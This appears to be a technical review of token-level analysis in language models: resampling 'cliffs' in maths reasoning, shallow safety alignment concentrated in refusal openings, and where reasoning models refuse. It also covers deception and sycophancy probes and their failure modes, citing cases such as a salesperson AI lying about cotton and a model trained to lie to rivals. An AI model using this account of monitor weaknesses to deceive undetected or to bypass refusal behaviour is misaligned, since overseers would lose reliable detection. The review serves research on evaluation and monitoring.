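$$\Delta_t > \tau + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_t, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_t = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{N} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}}$$

The constant $\tau$, set at 0.1, excludes small drops, and the other term allows for random error in the estimates. In one solution, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34. With $N = 64$, the standard error is 0.083 and the threshold is 0.24, so the drop of 0.35 counts as a cliff. The threshold always lies between 0.18 and 0.24, so a solution whose success rate never reaches 0.18 cannot have a cliff.

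Ko and colleagues tested seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 230 maths problems, from school level to the AIME 2025 competition. Each model wrote one solution per problem, and the researchers resampled at every token until the success rate had stayed at zero for 20 tokens. This took 4,047 GPU-hours, or about 2.5 GPU-hours per solution.

Of the 1,610 solutions, 358 contained at least one cliff, for a total of 709 cliffs. Of those 358, 116 (32%) still ended with the right answer. In one of them, Qwen3-4B passed two cliffs, wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic, and its success rate rose back to 0.80. Neither cliff was at the number it had miscalculated.

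Ko and colleagues tested whether the cliffs mattered by generating new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each of the 242 wrong solutions that had one. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a school-level problem set, 60% of continuations succeeded from before the cliff and 23% from after it. The average gap over all 242 solutions was 23 percentage points.

They also compared cliffs with Lin and colleagues' critical tokens by resampling from before each. Starting before the first cliff recovered more answers in 18 of the 19 comparable combinations of model and problem set. These are some of the success rates:

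| | Before the first cliff | Before the critical token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM1K | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 28.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, AIME 2025 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2025 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

A wrong solution scored zero if it had no token of the relevant kind, which lowered the score for cliffs because many wrong solutions have none. But much of the cliffs' advantage follows from the definitions, since a cliff must start from an estimated success rate of at least 18%, while a critical token can start from a rate as low as one in 64. The comparison shows that cliffs mark an earlier stage of failure, when the solution can still be saved, but not that they are better at identifying its cause.

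A failing solution can start to go wrong at one token, contain its visible mistake at another, and become unrecoverable at a third. A system that repairs answers should restart from before the cliff, while one that predicts failure can rely more on the critical token than on the cliff, since one-third of the solutions with a cliff recover.

### False cliffs

Many of the 709 cliffs are probably noise. The true success rate before a token is the average of the rates after every possible next token, weighted by their probabilities:

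$$P(\text{success} \mid c_{<t}) = \sum_v p_t(v)\,P(\text{success} \mid c_{<t}, v)$$

The success rate cannot fall by more than $1-q$ at a token that the model chose with probability $q$. Yet Ko and colleagues classify from 9% of cliffs for Llama-3.2-1B to 48% for Qwen3-8B as *deterministic*, meaning that the model gave the token a probability above 0.99. The true drop at such a token is at most 0.01, so a measured drop of 0.18 or more must come almost entirely from chance.

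Drops that large rarely occur by chance, but the method checks every token. If the true success rate stays at 0.5, each token has about a 0.3% probability of looking like a cliff, so the method will flag roughly one false cliff per 300 tokens.

Several of Ko and colleagues' other results fit this explanation:

- Every cliff had a measured drop of at least 0.18. In the new samples from wrong solutions, however, the average gap was only 0.16 for the Qwen3 models and 0.13 for Gemma, which have high shares of deterministic cliffs. It was 0.29 for the Llama models, which have lower shares.
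- Comparing success rates only at the ends of four-token blocks detected just 41% of the cliffs. Ko and colleagues attribute this to quick recoveries, but a single unlucky estimate would produce the same pattern.
- Training Llama-3.1-8B to avoid deterministic cliffs left its GSM8K accuracy at 82.1%, compared with 82.2% before training. Training on cliffs where the model's top choice was uncertain raised it to 84.6%, although that training set was also larger.

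Ko and colleagues suggest instead that deterministic cliffs reflect a bias shared by a model family. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B preferred the same token at 44 of the larger model's 46 deterministic cliffs and at all 37 of the smaller model's. But two related models would probably agree on most near-certain tokens anyway.

The cliffs where the model picked a less likely token are more credible. Qwen3-8B had 17 of these, and replacing the token with the model's top choice raised the success rate in 15.

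### Three cases

Three examples illustrate how the tests fail in different circumstances. In the methotrexate reply, one word reverses the meaning. In the reply about doubling a dose, the opening "Yes" determines everything after it. In an assessment of a business plan, every sentence is slightly too favourable, so the evidence of flattery is spread over the whole text.

| | One word reverses the meaning | An early choice fixes the rest | Evidence is spread out |
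|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Works | May mark a consequence | Fails |
| Two models | Works unless both are wrong | Works if they differ on the choice | Fails for single tokens, works as a sum |
| Resampling | Fails if the model is confident | Works if the model could have chosen otherwise | Fails |
| Removing context | Works if the context gives the answer | Marks consequences | Fails |
| Entropy | Fails if the model is confident | Works if the model was uncertain | Fails |

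A model that has the methotrexate dosing wrong might write "day" with a probability of 0.97. Continuations from before that word succeed at most 3% of the time, so writing it lowers the success rate by at most 3 percentage points, which is too little to count as a cliff. If "week" is the only alternative, the entropy is 0.13 nats. Resampling and entropy both miss the word because the model hardly ever writes anything else. Substituting "week" would show that the word decides the outcome. Removing context helps detect the word if the prompt included the prescription, but not if the model learned the dose in training.

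When "Yes" comes first, resampling shows a large drop at that word, provided that "No" was a real possibility, and little change afterwards. Two models that differ on the question disagree at "Yes" and may then largely agree, because both are continuing from it. A context test instead marks the consequences of the choice, because many later words become less predictable without "Yes", while "Yes" itself has no earlier part of the reply to remove. A reader looking for the dangerous part might also mark the closing recommendation. Refusals often depend on their opening words as this reply depends on "Yes".

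In the business assessment, no single token is critical. Suppose each of its 200 tokens is slightly more likely under a flattering model than under an honest one, with a log ratio of 0.05. The log ratios add up to 10, so the whole text is about 22,000 times as likely under the flattering model. Resampling could show the chance of an honest assessment falling gradually from 0.9 to 0.1, by 0.004 per token.

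Gradual declines may be common in maths solutions too. About 40% of the four-token blocks in which Ko and colleagues found a significant drop contained no cliff token, though chance may explain some of these. Evidence spread across many tokens might also help explain why plain perplexity predicted accuracy better than LongPPL in Prasad and colleagues' experiments. For text like this, a sum or mean over all tokens works better than any search for key tokens.

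### Are 5–10% of tokens key?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, claim that only about 5–10% of tokens are key. They are responding to a common argument that language models cannot write long texts reliably. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token text is free of errors only 37% of the time, and longer texts are almost certain to contain one. Arbuzov and colleagues divide the $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, and the rest, with a much lower error rate $e_{\text{non}}$:

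$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They base the 5–10% figure on two sources that measure different things and do not really agree. They see agreement between the two and suggest that it reflects a structural property of language.

Fang and colleagues found that under 10% of tokens in government reports depend strongly on distant text. Arbuzov and colleagues present this as 9% of tokens in "natural text". They also attribute LongPPL's correlation of −0.96 with benchmark scores to these tokens, but that correlation holds only for the smaller set that passes both filters.

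*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes software that attacks text classifiers by changing words in an input until the classifier assigns a different label. In the paper's example, replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" changes the rating from positive to negative. This measures how easily someone can fool a classifier by editing its input, but it doesn't identify which words in a model's output depend on distant text or make that output correct.

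Morris and colleagues tested 45 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. The share of words the attacks changed ranged from 1.2% to 25.1%, and was between 5% and 10% in only ten combinations. The attacks changed 1–7% of the words in long film reviews and 11–21% in single sentences from reviews.

Other measures give a still wider range:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Tokens in government reports with a long-short difference above 2 (Fang and colleagues) | under 10% |
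| Words changed to fool a classifier (Morris and colleagues) | 1.2–25.1% |
| Tokens in maths solutions with entropy above 0.056 (Ko and colleagues) | 22–36% |
| Tokens in books that become easier to predict when the context doubles (Hu and colleagues) | 40–55% |

A fixed percentage would also undermine Arbuzov and colleagues' prediction that reliability declines slowly with length because $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $k$ is always 9% of $n$, reliability still declines exponentially. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, a 1,000-token text is correct 40% of the time and a 10,000-token text about 0.01% of the time. The longer film reviews needed a smaller percentage of changes, which fits slower growth in $k$ better than a fixed share. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

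Their central idea, that errors on a minority of tokens cause most of the damage, may well be right for many tasks. But no single percentage works as $f$ in the dilution formula for every task, so researchers have to measure it for each one, using a test that suits their purpose.

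## Refusals and the first tokens of a reply

The first few tokens of a chatbot's reply usually decide whether it refuses a harmful request, and a reply that does not open with a refusal often goes on to comply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern *shallow safety alignment* in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In their account, safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply. Later predictions stay close to those of the *base model*, the version of the model before such training.

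"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B's chat version opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. These openings indicate a refusal, but it takes an experiment to show whether they also cause it.

### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

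Qi and colleagues started each of the two base models' replies with the first words of a refusal and let the models continue. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without these opening words of refusal, the chat versions produced harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time, so the words made the base models about as harmless as the chat versions. This is probably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what someone asked, and a base model learns this from ordinary text.

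Adding "but I cannot" to "I apologize" cut the remaining harm by a factor of 7 for Llama and 14 for Gemma. An apology can introduce either help or a refusal, so whether the model refuses depends partly on tokens that come shortly after the start of the reply.

The experiment shows that a refusal opening is enough to make most replies harmless, but not that the trained models differ from the base models only in their openings. A harmless reply is also not necessarily a good refusal, since off-topic rambling from a base model is harmless too.

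### Divergence by position

To see where the trained and base models differ, Qi and colleagues computed the KL divergence separately at each position $k$ of a reply $y$ to a request $x$:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

For both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The replies in this test were harmful answers written by another model. At the first position, the models' input is only the request. At position 50, it also includes the first 49 tokens of a harmful answer, so a low divergence there means the trained model would continue that answer much as the base model would.

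The refusal-opening experiment gives indirect evidence of how far the models diverge along a refusal, which the curve does not measure. A base model that can continue a refusal probably assigns high probability to many of the refusal's later words. Those words would then be shared tokens, and a mean over the whole refusal would dilute the difference at the opening.

In one example, Llama-2-7B-Chat used 325 tokens to refuse a request for instructions on breaking into a house. Suppose a safe model gives each of the refusal's first three tokens a probability of 0.9, an unsafe model gives each 0.05, and both have a mean loss of 0.4 on the remaining 322 tokens.

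| | Safe model | Unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing the three opening tokens | 73% | 0.01% |
| Perplexity, first three tokens | 1.1 | 20 |
| Perplexity, all 325 tokens | 1.49 | 1.53 |

The safe model is almost 6,000 times as likely to begin this refusal, but the overall perplexities are nearly equal.

Mean KL divergence has the same weakness. A divergence of 5 on three tokens and zero on the rest averages 0.046 over the reply. A change of tone that produced a divergence of 0.046 on every token would give the same mean, although it might have nothing to do with safety.

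### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to what models see in training. In one common stage, a model imitates replies written by people, who have no reason to start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish. In another, the model earns rewards for its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. In support of this explanation, they found that training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals increased the divergence at later positions.

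*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation, based on how strongly each token affects training. A language model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, raising its logit lowers its loss at a rate of $1-p$. This rate is 0.95 for a token at probability 0.05, but only 0.01 for a token at 0.99. If the base model already predicts the later words of a refusal well, those words have little effect on training.

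Their main premise, *autoregressive consistency*, is that the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once a reply is under way. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon$$

They also assume that a constant $C$ limits how strongly the model's parameters can affect its logits. The argument then has four steps:

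1. Let $A_t$ be the table of rates at which each probability changes with each logit. The sum of its squared entries is at most $1-p^2$, which is less than $2\epsilon$ after $t_c$.
2. The gradient of the later probabilities with respect to the parameters is therefore smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
3. In a refusal of $T$ tokens, the later tokens together contribute at most about $C\,\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}\,(T-t_c)$ to the gradient of the training loss. This covers both imitation of refusals and, up to a constant, a common method of training on preference pairs.
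4. If the training steps are small enough and the model's predictions change smoothly, the later probabilities stay close to those of the base model throughout training.

The intuition is sound, but the proof leaves much unproven. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities two base models gave each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The mean probability rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, far from certainty. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound in the proof's first step is 1, which every distribution satisfies, so it rules nothing out. Lyu and colleagues treat their measurements as support for a weaker version of their premise.

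That measurement is an average, so a mean of 0.5 could come from tokens that all have a probability near 0.5, or from an even mix of near-certain and very unlikely ones. In the second case, half the later tokens would barely affect training, while the other half would affect it strongly. The spread of probabilities at each position would help distinguish these cases.

The limit in the third step also grows with the length of the reply. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the 320 later tokens of a 325-token refusal could together contribute as much as $46C$, while the five opening tokens can contribute at most about $7C$. So even when the premise holds, the limit does not guarantee that the opening contributes more than the later tokens.

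The theorem also assumes that training changes the opening, which its condition on small steps makes harder to explain. If $\epsilon$ and the permitted change in later predictions are both 0.01, and $C$ applies to the opening too, training could change the probability of an opening token by no more than about 0.03, far too little to turn compliance into refusal. The theorem gives a reason why later predictions would barely change, but it doesn't explain how training changes the opening. The other explanation, based on missing training examples, has better support.

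### "I" opens most refusals

Newer models also use stock openings when they refuse. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the first few tokens of a safety-trained model's refusals *safety trigger tokens*. They collected 72 refusals from each of eight models, two for each of 36 harmful requests. "I" was the first token in 86% of Vicuna-7B's refusals and 87.5% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's. Every refusal from the other six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, began with that token.

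The sample contains only refusals, and helpful replies can also begin with "I", so the sample can't show how often a reply that opens with "I" is a refusal. Suppose "I" opens every refusal and 30% of helpful replies. The natural logarithm of the ratio is then 1.2, which is weak evidence of a refusal. If the next token is "cannot" in 90% of the refusals and 1% of the helpful replies that begin with "I", its log ratio is 4.5, so the second token provides most of the evidence.

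Gu and colleagues found further evidence of this when they made models start every reply with a token drawn from the models' usual refusal openings, in most cases "I". On 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama-2's refusal rate rose only from 41.2% to 42.4%, and Qwen2.5's from 2% to 4%. Gemma-2's rose more, from 12% to 20.8%. Forcing one token lowered Llama-2's score for useful answers by about 1.5%, but forcing two lowered it by 11% and forcing four by 23.5%. Longer openings evidently constrain the rest of the reply much more than "I" does.

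The forced token made harmful replies to adversarial prompts much rarer in many tests, so it has some causal effect. But the effect depends on the request, and a reply can still switch between complying and refusing after its opening. In one example, Llama-2 began "I'm happy to help!" and then declined to give the dangerous information. An evaluator who read only the opening would misclassify that reply.

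### Models that reason first

A *reasoning model* writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the first token it generates is not the first token of the answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and compared each with an ordinary chat model from the same family. All three had learned to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

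For each pair, they derived activation directions associated with refusal and measured how strongly each token's activations pointed along them. Let $G_{-1}$ be the chat model's value of this refusal signal minus the reasoning model's just before generation, and $G_0$ the same difference at the first generated token. They divided the change, $G_0-G_{-1}$, by the average size of the four signals. If the chat model's signal stays at 4 while the reasoning model's falls from 3 to 1, the difference grows from 1 to 3, and the result is 2/3, or 67%.

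The average across 100 harmful prompts per pair was 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 189% for the 8-billion one and 100% for the 14-billion one. Yang and colleagues call this loss of the refusal signal *onset refusal collapse* and argue that it contributes to unsafe replies.

Their best evidence comes from making the models begin with "Safety", which cut the share of harmful replies from 49% to 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% for the 8-billion one. Left alone, both models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refuse. The first word can therefore affect whether a reply is harmful, even though the usual first word gives little indication of whether the model will refuse. As with "day" in the methotrexate reply, substituting the word exposes this effect, but resampling would miss it.

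The link between the measured drop and unsafe replies is weaker:

- The 7-billion model produced more harmful replies than the 8-billion one, although its drop was about a ninth as large.
- The 8-billion model's refusal signal also dropped on harmless prompts.
- Inside the 8-billion model, words such as "Sorry" lost ground to "Okay" whether or not it later refused.
- To find the parts of the chat model that matter for refusal, Yang and colleagues looked for those that affect its choice between "Sure" and "I" as a first word. A model that opens with "Okay" may score low on the resulting directions simply because it uses a different opening.

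Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found the failure at the end of the reasoning instead. They trained a probe to predict refusal from activations and applied it to every token, including in two of the models that Yang and colleagues later studied. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and dropped at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

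The two results conflict less than they appear to. Yin and colleagues rescaled the positions in each text to a range of 0 to 100, so that texts of different lengths could share a graph. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a dip at a single token takes up a tenth of a unit and could easily disappear. They also trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and non-refusals from ordinary conversations, so a high score may partly reflect a dangerous subject. A model could detect the danger throughout its reasoning without ever being set to refuse.

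Resampling gives a more direct answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) cut the reasoning after each sentence, generated ten new continuations from there, and scored each from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For the same 8-billion-parameter model, the scores often stopped varying after the first sentence. Two opening sentences that both started with "Okay, so" and meant almost the same thing led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each, so the words that settled the outcome came after the shared opening.

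By contrast, the outcomes of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that learned to reason about written safety policies, settled gradually as it reasoned. The comparison used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different reasoning from the same prompt led to different outcomes, so it provides little evidence about requests that a model always refuses. The models also differ in size and design, so the contrast can't be attributed to safety training alone.

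### Is it a general rule?

If training determines where the decision to refuse or comply falls, developers should be able to move it. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, tried this by training two models to write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", and then a reply. They found that the divergence caused by the extra training was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token, and then faded.

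This curve shows that training had its largest effect some way into the text, but it doesn't show what happens before and after an actual decision. To compare the models on identical text, Ma and colleagues used replies from a model without the new format, and those replies contain no assessment or decision. The marked "decision position" is where the label usually appears when the trained model writes its own reply.

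Their interventions are more convincing. When they wrote "REFUSE" into the decision line, even the models without the extra training replied safely in all 104 test conversations. Leaving out the decision line during training hurt the results more than any other change they tried, while leaving out the assessment hurt them much less. With one form of reward, the method raised the Llama model's average safety score from 59.9% to 90.4%, but it also raised the rate at which the model refused harmless questions in one test from 10.0% to 20.4%.

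Diffusion language models start with a masked or noisy reply and fill it in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right, so the first tokens they generate may not be the first tokens in the reply. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that making such models produce refusal tokens in early steps can improve safety. The words at the start of the reply also had a strong influence, so both a token's position and the step at which it appears need measuring.

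These results suggest that the very first tokens matter largely because of one style of training, in which a model answers at once and learns refusals with stock openings. More broadly, once generated text has turned toward refusing or complying, it tends to continue that way. The turn can come in the first few words, in the first sentence of the reasoning or in an explicit decision line, and in GPT-OSS-20B it seems to happen gradually. Evaluators should therefore measure where it happens in each model.

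### What to report by position

For a model that answers directly, a useful report would give the loss or KL divergence separately for each of the first ten or so tokens, with averages for later stretches. It should state whether the text was a refusal, a harmful answer or the model's own reply, because the results mean different things for each. It would also include the total over the opening tokens, since that doesn't shrink as the reply gets longer.

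The harmful-reply rate should also be split by how the reply begins. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that open with a refusal | 950 | 600 |
| Harmful replies among these | 5 (0.5%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Replies with another opening | 50 | 400 |
| Harmful replies among these | 35 (70%) | 35 (9%) |
| Harmful replies overall | 4% | 4% |

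Models C and D have the same overall rate of safe replies, but replies that don't open with a refusal are rarely safe from Model C and usually safe from Model D. This does not prove that the opening makes replies safe, because the requests that don't get a refusal opening may be unusual. Resampling from successive points in a smaller set of replies would test whether the opening has that effect.

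Reasoning models need separate scores for the reasoning and the answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark that scores both, Claude Sonnet 4 got 98.98% for the safety of its answers but only 48.89% for the safety of its reasoning. Averaging the two gives about 74%, which describes neither. Graphs of a refusal signal should line up the texts at fixed events, such as the first and last tokens of the reasoning and the first token of the answer.

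Each of these measurements also needs a comparison with harmless prompts. If the signal drops just as sharply when someone asks for a bread recipe, the drop probably reflects how the model starts writing and is weak evidence of whether it will refuse.

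## Probes for deception and sycophancy

Lies and flattery have no stock opening like "I cannot", so anyone building a probe for them has to choose which tokens to score and how to combine the scores. Bajwa and Poesio tested these choices on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using probes for deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's false belief), and *high-stakes* conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm.

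They trained five probes for each behaviour. The simplest kind uses the *difference of means*:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \theta \cdot h$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average activations of examples with and without the behaviour. One such probe used only the last token in the detection mask, and another averaged the scores of all the tokens in it. Two more did the same with logistic regression. The fifth, an *attention probe*, learned how much weight to give each token:

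$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot h_s)}, \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t + b$$

Training fits $q$, $w$ and $b$ together. Depending on $q$, the weights $a_t$ can be nearly equal, as in a plain mean, or fall almost entirely on one word.

### What each mask covers

For deception, Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words from each of 306 true facts. They put each fragment in the assistant's turn, after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. A fragment such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" can still end truthfully or falsely. The mask selects only the fragment. For sycophancy, the mask selects the assistant's reply but not the user's claim, because a probe that used the claim could learn to tell true claims from false ones instead.

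The high-stakes examples are requests from users. In one, the user wants help assessing the risk that a dam will fail, and in its low-stakes partner, the user wants help designing a park. The stakes depend on the whole situation, so the mask keeps all the user's words and leaves out only the template tokens, such as the markers for the start and end of each turn. These tokens were identical in both classes and made up 53% of a training example, and Bajwa and Poesio removed them because they diluted the pooled signal.

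If the identical tokens always had the same scores and made up 53% of every text, they would shrink every difference between the texts' average scores equally and leave their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged. But their share varies with length. The dam and park requests each have 31 template tokens, which is 56% of the first and 62% of the second. If every template token scored 0 and every other token scored 1, the dam request would average 0.44 and the park request 0.38, only because their lengths differ. Template tokens after the request can also have different activations, since the model has processed the request by then, so removing them may discard some signal.

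A mask can also start too early. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) examined cases in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct deceived without being told to. Probes could detect almost none of this deception at the last token of the prompt, and probes trained on the response mostly did better.

### The city of Bishkek

In one sycophancy example, a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks what the model believes. The sycophantic reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany." The candid reply has "Kyrgyzstan" instead. The mask covers 12 tokens for the sycophantic reply and 14 for the candid one, because "Kyrgyzstan" takes more tokens than "Germany".

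A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so those of the two conversations are identical until the name of the country. If two replies have the same length $n$ and first differ after position $k$, the gap between their mean scores is

$$\bar{s} - \bar{s}' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t>k}(s_t - s'_t)$$

In the Bishkek pair, only the country and the full stop can contribute to the gap. The earlier words still affect the AUROC, because it compares each sycophantic reply with every candid one, including replies about other cities. Differences between the subjects then add noise to the mean.

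Suppose every reply has 12 tokens, and each of the last two scores 1 on average in sycophantic replies and −1 in candid ones. Suppose also that the average score of the first ten tokens varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the last two scores vary together with the same standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, scoring replies by the last token gives an AUROC above 0.99, while scoring them by the mean of all 12 tokens gives about 0.71.

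The measured loss was smaller. These are the AUROCs on four test sets that differ from the training data:

| Probe | Sycophancy: maths | High stakes: real conversations | Deception: identical replies | Deception: different replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 0.687 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.802 | 0.737 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.847 | 0.686 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
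| Logistic regression, mean | 0.825 | 0.774 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Attention probe | 0.861 | 0.755 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

In the maths set, a professor makes a claim such as 18 − 12 = 5, and the model either agrees or corrects it. The two mean-pooled probes came last. The mean-pooled difference-of-means probe did worst, even though Bajwa and Poesio had used that kind of probe to choose the layer, which should have helped it.

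Averaging hurts some types of probe more than others. On the maths set, it lowered the score by 0.077 for the difference of means but only 0.022 for logistic regression. On new examples from the training subjects, the drops were 0.048 and 0.005. Logistic regression probably loses less because it can learn to ignore features that vary with the subject, which the difference of means cannot do.

The attention probe came second on maths. In one sycophantic example, it put 0.38 of its weight on the answer word, whereas a plain mean over 12 tokens would give each token 0.08.

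The choice of pooling matters more at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the difference-of-means probe caught 20% of sycophantic maths replies when it used the last token and 1.8% when it averaged over tokens.

It is less clear that these probes detect sycophancy. In 29% of the candid training examples, the model agrees with a user who is right. A probe that detected only agreement would tie these examples with the sycophantic replies and rank the other 71% below them, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the maths set has a similar share, the best result there, 0.879, is only slightly better than detecting agreement alone. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut. The score of 0.976 on the training subjects is too high for agreement alone to explain.

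### When the evidence is spread out

Averaging worked better than using only the last token for detecting high-stakes conversations. On 2,984 real conversations, mean pooling with logistic regression scored highest, at 0.774, while both last-token probes scored about 0.69. McKenzie and colleagues, who built the original high-stakes probes, had found the same pattern.

The request about the dam mentions a risk, a failure, lives at stake and a need for guidance now. Each is a weak clue that the stakes are high, and averaging many such clues cancels some of the noise. Suppose each of 100 tokens scores 0.2 standard deviations higher in high-stakes texts, with independent noise. One token then gives an AUROC of 0.56, and the mean of all 100 gives 0.92. In a real text, the last token can do better than a random one because its activations reflect some of the earlier text, but here much of that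 text was evidently missing from them.

No probe was accurate enough to serve as an alarm with few false positives. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best one, the attention probe, caught 7% of the high-stakes conversations.

### Identical replies with different activations

The same word can have different activations in two replies, as with "cupboard" in the methotrexate replies, and the deception results show that probes can use the difference. AI Liar, the smaller of the two test sets, has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version that contain exactly the same reply. In one scenario, a salesperson AI tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. According to the AI's instructions, this is true in one version and false in the other.

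Someone who saw only the replies could do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. Yet four of the five probes scored above 0.95, even though the mask covers only the reply. In the Bishkek pair, by contrast, the shared words came before the difference, so their activations were identical. Identical tokens are guaranteed to give a probe no information only if everything before them is identical too.

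Bajwa and Poesio call the deception in AI Liar *context-defined*. They call it *content-defined* in Roleplaying, their other test set, because each of the 371 scenarios has one set of instructions, one question and two different answers. In one scenario, a student who has missed a deadline admits to poor time management in one answer and invents a grandmother's surgery in the other. The best probe reached only 0.706 on Roleplaying, even though the words of the two answers differ.

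The training data probably explain much of this. In the training pairs, as in AI Liar, only the instructions differ, so a probe can succeed by detecting their effect on the activations. In Roleplaying, the instructions are the same for both answers, so a probe can't use that effect to tell them apart. Model size may also matter. Bajwa and Poesio note that a logistic regression probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model.

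### Deception or the instruction to deceive?

If a probe scores high on identical replies, the activations differ, but the probe may not be detecting deception. In the T-shirt example, the deceptive version also tells the AI that it really needs a high reward and will get one for making the sale. A probe that detected only this pressure would still separate the two versions.

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that the standard training data for deception probes consists of pairs that differ only in an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and that a probe that is almost perfect on such data can score below chance on other data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, while the training data explained 2.5%. The paper interprets this as evidence that probes detect the intent to deceive, but probes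 that detect the wording of the instruction could produce the same result.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from the instruction. They had three models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. At first, false answers always followed a character's instruction and true ones the assistant's, so the instruction alone gave away the label. They then placed both answers after the character's instruction, and many of the eight existing probes they tested failed.

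In another test, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. It gives either a correct 13 in round brackets or a wrong 11 in square brackets, so a probe that detects obedience will score the wrong answer higher. All eight probes failed at least one of three tests of this kind.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied an extreme case. A model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either. With a rival they are always opposite, so the same probe's two AUROCs must satisfy

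$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals. A truth probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones, while a probe trained on both scored 1.000. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, even though the first probe scored far below chance. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the bit, so the second probe may have detected a copy from the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

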